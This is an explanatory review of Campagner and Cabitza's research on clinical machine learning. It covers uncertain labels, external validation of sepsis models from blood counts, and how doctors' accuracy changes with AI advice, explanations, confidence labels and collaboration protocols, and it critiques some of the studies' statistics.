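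That is a bigger problem in medicine than in judging hate speech. A knee ligament is either torn or intact, whatever the radiologists think, so a 6–5 vote may reflect the scan's quality or the radiologists' training more than the state of the knee. The authors accept that some disagreement is simply error. They list separating error from real differences in perspective as an open problem, and ask when it is possible. Until someone solves it, the strong form is easier to defend where no later test could settle the answer. A surgical finding or laboratory result that does settle it is a better label than any vote.

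Their other advice is easier to adopt. They advise developers to let raters choose several labels or none, record each rater's confidence, and publish the individual labels along with the final ones. Developers should also report how many raters took part, how experienced they were, how well they agreed and how their labels were combined. In the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*, Cabitza (2026) describes ground truthing as perhaps the most fundamental flaw in such models.

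### Testing models in other hospitals

Other things besides labels can differ between a model's training data and the patients it is later used on. Another hospital may treat sicker people, use different equipment or define a disease differently. External validation tests a model on data from a different place than the one where it was built.

External validation became a large part of Campagner and Cabitza's work during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they and Anna Carobene used machine learning to detect infection from routine blood tests. The first of these papers on Campagner's publication list is a feasibility study from 2020. In 2021 he and his co-authors published papers on developing and externally validating such models, and a general guide to external validation, *The importance of being external*. Campagner has continued to use the method since then.

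A patient's measurements can also vary while their health stays the same. A blood value, for example, can change from one day to the next or from one analyser to another. If the value is close to a model's cut-off, this variation may change the model's output. Campagner, Lorenzo Famiglini, Carobene and Cabitza studied this "instantial variation" in *Everything is varied* (2023), and in the subtitle they call its effect on the reliability of machine learning surprising.

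Both concerns arise in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms for Sepsis Detection*, Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025) used data from 5,344 patients in five Italian hospitals. They trained their models on emergency patients in Palermo and tested them on five other groups. The models used age, sex and blood measurements, including monocyte distribution width (MDW), which measures how much monocytes, a type of white blood cell, vary in size.

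| Patient group | Patients | With sepsis | Definition of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palermo, emergency (training) | 1,809 | 83 (5%) | Sepsis-2 |
| Udine, emergency | 938 | 63 (7%) | Sepsis-2 |
| Arezzo, emergency, suspected sepsis only | 308 | 76 (25%) | Sepsis-3 |
| Palermo, intensive care | 75 | 22 (29%) | Sepsis-3 |
| Padua, intensive care | 2,114 | 709 (34%) | Sepsis-3 |
| Galeazzi, Milan, intensive care | 100 | 6 (6%) | Not stated |

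The Padua figure of 2,114 patients may count repeat blood tests as separate patients, because it would mean about 24 new intensive-care patients a day over the 12 weeks the data cover.

The authors scored the models mainly by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 in a first test on a quarter of the Palermo emergency patients, who had been held back for this purpose, and from 0.75 to 0.95 on the outside groups.

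The model with the highest AUC in Palermo combines many small decision trees. Its main advantage over MDW alone was fewer false alarms. Only about 21 of the roughly 450 patients in the Palermo test had sepsis. The model found 18 of them and raised about 12 false alarms, while a simple MDW cut-off found 19 but raised about 49. The paper gives the model's detection rate as 86%, plus or minus 3 points. That margin is too narrow because it was calculated as if all 450 patients had sepsis. With 21 cases, it is about 15 points.

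Every model did worse on the outside groups. None of the drops was statistically significant, but in groups with 6 or 22 sepsis cases even a large drop would be hard to detect. The authors also used a method from *As if sand were stone* to measure how closely each group resembled the training data. Udine and the Galeazzi differed most from it, and in those two groups the tree-based model scored poorly on practical benefit, a measure that weighs correct alarms against false ones.

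The Galeazzi's analyser does not measure MDW, so the value was estimated from the patients' other results. The model then raised many false alarms for each case it found.

The sepsis labels are uncertain here too. Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ dysfunction, which emergency departments often lack the data to assess, so the Palermo emergency labels follow the older Sepsis-2 definition. Campagner and colleagues argue that their models can cope with the change of definition. However, their data cannot isolate the effect of that change, because each group they list under Sepsis-3 also differs from the training group in being either in intensive care or limited to suspected cases.

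The study also tested cautious inference, in which the models made no prediction when their estimated probability of sepsis was between 25% and 75%. In Palermo, the tree-based model still made predictions for 97% of patients, and the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 60% to 72%. In the outside groups, the models usually made predictions for more than 70% of patients. Part of the improvement comes from leaving difficult patients out of the score, and a doctor still has to decide about them.

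With clinicians' help, the authors also reduced one of the models to a rule that a doctor could apply by hand:

- If MDW is above 24.1, suspect sepsis.
- If MDW is between 20.5 and 24.1 and the neutrophil count is above 8.6, abstain.
- Otherwise, rule sepsis out.

In the Palermo test, this rule found 17 of the 21 sepsis cases, abstained on three and missed one. About 65% of its alarms were correct. The rule did roughly as well as the more complex models, although 21 cases are too few to show that they are equally good. All the data came from past records, so the study does not show whether patients would do better if doctors used the rule or the models. The authors call for studies that follow new patients.

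### From diagnosis to treatment

Treatment choices are harder to label than diagnoses. Hospital records show which operation a patient had and what happened afterwards, but not how the same patient would have fared with a different operation, so even a good result does not prove that the surgeon made the best choice. In *Weakly supervised treatment selection* (2026), Campagner, Cabitza and their co-authors apply weakly supervised learning to planning surgery for submandibular stones, which form in the salivary glands under the jaw.

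In *Modeling Unknowns* (2025), Campagner and Cabitza set out a broader programme for machine learning in healthcare that takes uncertainty into account. They wrote the paper with Elia Biganzoli, Clara Balsano and Cristina Cereda, and describe it as a "vision" for the field.

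## What have he and Cabitza found about people who decide with AI advice?

An accurate model can still make decisions worse if people follow its mistakes and ignore its good advice. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and gives a first answer for each. The doctor then sees the advice of a model that is right on 80 of them, and gives a final answer:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
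| Right | Right | Right | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

The doctor was right on 70 scans before the advice and on 67 after it. On nine scans the doctor gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, which is the typical result of automation bias. On 18 the doctor rejected correct advice. The cause may be algorithm aversion, an excessive distrust of machines, or attachment to one's own first answer, which Campagner and Cabitza call self-anchoring bias or, in some papers, conservatism bias. A doctor who always knew which answer to trust would have been right on 94 scans.

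At the CHI conference in 2023, Cabitza, Campagner and three co-authors proposed ways to measure "technology dominance", in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. Dominance is the extent to which people change their minds after seeing the advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, calculate it in two parts:

strength = changed answers / all answers given with advice

orientation = (changes to a right answer − changes to a wrong answer) / all changes

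In the example, the strength is 15/100 = 0.15 and the orientation is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. Orientation runs from −1 to +1, and a negative value means most changes were for the worse.

Neither number reflects the 18 scans on which the doctor should have changed an answer but didn't. Two odds ratios from the CHI paper address this omission. The automation bias ratio compares accepting wrong advice with rejecting it, here (9/91) / (5/95) = 1.9. The self-anchoring bias ratio compares rejecting correct advice with accepting it, here (18/82) / (6/94) = 3.4. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right response.

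### How doctors treat a second opinion

Two papers from 2026 apply these measures to largely the same clinical studies, so they are not independent evidence. In each study, people judged real past cases in an online questionnaire, saw the advice of an AI (usually a simulated one) and answered again. *Under what influence* has these results:

| Study | People | Cases | AI accuracy | Answers changed | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
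|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 120 | 80% | 6% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 21 | 20 | 70% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 12 | 78% | 24% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | up to 90 | 80% | 8% | 0.21 | 1.90 |

People rarely changed their answers, and automation bias was not the main problem in any of the four studies. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled the same data and found that people switched to the AI's answer in only 28% of disagreements. Accuracy still rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points (2 according to the abstract). The gain was about 9 points for X-rays but only 1 point for MRI, which could be due to chance.

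The MRI radiologists' apparent stubbornness did little harm to their accuracy. They were 79% accurate without help and the AI was 80% accurate, so on a yes-or-no question each was right in about half of their disagreements. Following the AI more often would have helped only if the radiologists could tell its good advice from its bad. *Under what influence* also overstates what they gained from the AI when it reports one error avoided for every 19 scans. A gain of one percentage point is one error avoided in about 100 scans. The figure of 19 comes from a formula that scales the gain by how much the radiologists differed from one another.

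Both papers also report "appropriate reliance", a measure meant to summarise all this in one number. It counts a case as a success if the person's final answer is right even though their first answer or the advice was wrong. If both were right, the case counts only if the person becomes more confident. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer were all wrong, it counts only if the person becomes less confident. *Calibrating Reliance* reports an average of 28% and concludes that clinicians use AI advice poorly.

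That is too harsh. In the example above, a doctor who was right on 94 scans but never became more or less confident would score 38%. The measure is also unstable. For the ECG study it is 17% in *Calibrating Reliance*, 52% in *Under what influence* and 84% in a third paper, *Five Degrees of Separation*. This is probably because the ECG study did not record confidence. People agreed with the AI from the start on about 69% of the ECGs, and the three scores are close to the results of counting none, half or all of those cases as successes. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini want developers and regulators to use the measure, and suggest corrective action when it falls below 20%, which the ECG system does in only one of the three papers.

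### Who judges first?

A collaboration protocol is a set of rules for how people and an AI share a decision, including who judges first and when the advice appears. In an AI-first protocol, people see the advice together with the case, while in a human-first protocol they commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In *Rams, hounds and white boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) compared protocols with 12 radiologists reading 240 knee scans and 44 people reading 20 ECGs. They found that AI-first gave more accurate diagnoses than human-first, people alone or the AI alone.

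Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues extended the comparison in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025). They used the same kinds of cases, with slightly different numbers of people (14 radiologists, 44 ECG readers, 16 orthopaedists and 256 endoscopy participants), and added a protocol called displacement, in which the first doctor never sees the AI's answer. If the doctor and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second doctor judges the case without knowing either answer, and the second doctor's answer is final.

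| Protocol | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy | Human judgments per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% | 100 |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 0 |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested | 100 |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% | 200 |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% | 126–139 |

Displacement came top in three of the four studies. If people are right with probability H, the AI with probability A, and their errors are independent, its expected accuracy is

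H × A + [H × (1 − A) + (1 − H) × A] × H

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right, and the second covers disagreements that the second doctor settles correctly. For MRI this gives 0.76 × 0.80 + 0.344 × 0.76 = 0.87, which matches the observed figure. The formula also shows why displacement did badly on ECGs, where readers were right only 54% of the time, so asking a second one was little better than chance.

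Much of the benefit comes from having a second doctor. Without AI, three radiologists who were each right 76% of the time and erred independently would be right about 85% of the time by majority vote. The AI mainly saves work, because a second doctor is needed for only about a third of the scans.

In these studies, the authors only simulated the displacement protocol, by drawing at random from answers people had already given. In a real hospital, a second doctor might guess that a referred case was disputed and read it differently. The claim that displacement was significantly better is also unreliable, because the authors calculated its margin of error from the number of simulation runs and could have made that margin as small as they liked by adding more runs.

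The paper also offers a chart for choosing a protocol from three numbers: human accuracy, AI accuracy and appropriate reliance. According to the authors, it picked the best protocol in all four studies. For AI-first, the chart's estimate is the higher of AI accuracy and appropriate reliance. On ECGs, that estimate depends on the 84% figure. With either of the other two scores, it would be 70%, well short of the 82% observed. The human-first formula is also weak, giving about 77% for X-rays when the actual result was 88%.

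Papale, Lopiano and colleagues (2025), including Campagner and Cabitza, later asked whether a better protocol could let weaker clinicians outperform stronger ones in radiology. In *Process over Skill*, Cabitza (2026) tested nine variants of displacement and concluded that a well-organised process can matter more than each participant's skill.

### Do explanations help?

Cabitza leads InXAID, a project that examines how explanations and estimates of uncertainty affect clinical decisions. Italy's university ministry and the European Union's recovery fund finance it. According to his CV, Campagner helped write the proposal, including its scientific case and budget, and works on two of the project's work packages.

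*Rams, hounds and white boxes* presented early evidence that explanations of AI advice sometimes bring no benefit or make decisions worse, which it calls the "white-box paradox". This can happen, for example, when a plausible explanation persuades people to accept bad advice.

People can also do the opposite and reject correct advice, because an incoherent or irrelevant explanation makes them wary. This makes their decisions less accurate. Fregosi and her co-authors describe this as a "halo effect", a finding that apparently comes from *Explanations Considered Harmful* (2024), the group's prize-winning study of misleading explanations.

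*Under what influence* overstates how clearly its MRI and ECG studies show that explanations made self-anchoring bias worse. In the ECG study, people saw the advice, answered again, and only then read an explanation. Novices changed 25% of their answers with advice alone and 5% with explanations. The second figure probably counts only changes made after the explanation, when the people who were easiest to persuade had already switched. Most of those late changes were corrections, even though the researchers had made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant.

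The MRI comparison is fairer because radiologists saw coloured maps of the important image regions in half the cases and plain advice in the other half. When specialists agreed with the AI, they were wrong 15% of the time with the maps and 7% without. Among the less confident radiologists, every change of mind after plain advice was a correction, while changes made with the maps were more often for the worse. But there were only 12 radiologists, and neither kind of advice clearly affected the less confident group's accuracy.

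Campagner and colleagues recommend a type of AI for each kind of user, for example explanations for orthopaedic residents and no AI for specialists. The orthopaedic advice is based on seven people split into three groups, one of which seems to have had a single member. The researchers warn against generalising, because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number of tests.

### Confidence labels

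An AI system can also show a confidence level with its advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this on 184 adults from the general public. Each tried 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had solved about 26%.

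The label was helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. It was reversed on seven puzzles and showed medium confidence on the other five.

| | Helpful labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The labels clearly affected what people did. With reversed labels, people rejected good advice much more often and accepted more bad advice. They predictably did better with the helpful labels, since anyone who pays attention to confidence must do better when it points to the right answer. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because everyone saw the same label on the same puzzle, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

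The authors call the helpful labels "calibrated", but a calibrated system can still give a wrong answer with high confidence. If it assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 20 should be wrong. All 20 would count as miscalibrated in the study. Even a well-calibrated medical AI would sometimes mislead people in the way the reversed labels did.

Independent work supports the main finding. UC Irvine's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a talk abstract, describes a theoretical framework in which good decisions depend on both an AI's accuracy and its "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An earlier result is compatible with this, though it seems to point the other way. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research in which people decided better with uncalibrated advice,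 possibly because they take an adviser seriously only if it sounds very sure. Exaggerated confidence can still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas Fregosi and colleagues' reversed labels pointed people to the wrong answers.

### What the authors propose

*Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) proposes replacing most explanations with calibrated confidence scores, alerts when a case is unlike the training data, and similar past cases. The experiments on confidence support using the scores, provided they remain reliable in new hospitals. Campagner and his co-authors also suggest training doctors according to the mistake they tend to make, so that some learn to question the AI and others to take it more seriously.

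Their most debatable proposal is to add friction by making doctors commit to an answer before they see the advice. This doubles the number of judgments, and it was less accurate than showing the advice first in both studies that compared them, by 7 points on MRI and 16 on ECGs. Displacement needs fewer judgments, but a second doctor has to be available, and in the version they simulated, the first doctor never learns that anyone disagreed.

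Cabitza and colleagues defend friction mainly as a way to protect doctors' skills and sense of responsibility. When two protocols are about equally accurate, they would choose the one less likely to erode skills, such as human-first over displacement for X-rays. The concern is reasonable, but they rated how much each protocol erodes skills by their own judgment. Each of their studies covered a short period of use, and testing whether friction preserves skill would require following the same doctors for months or years.
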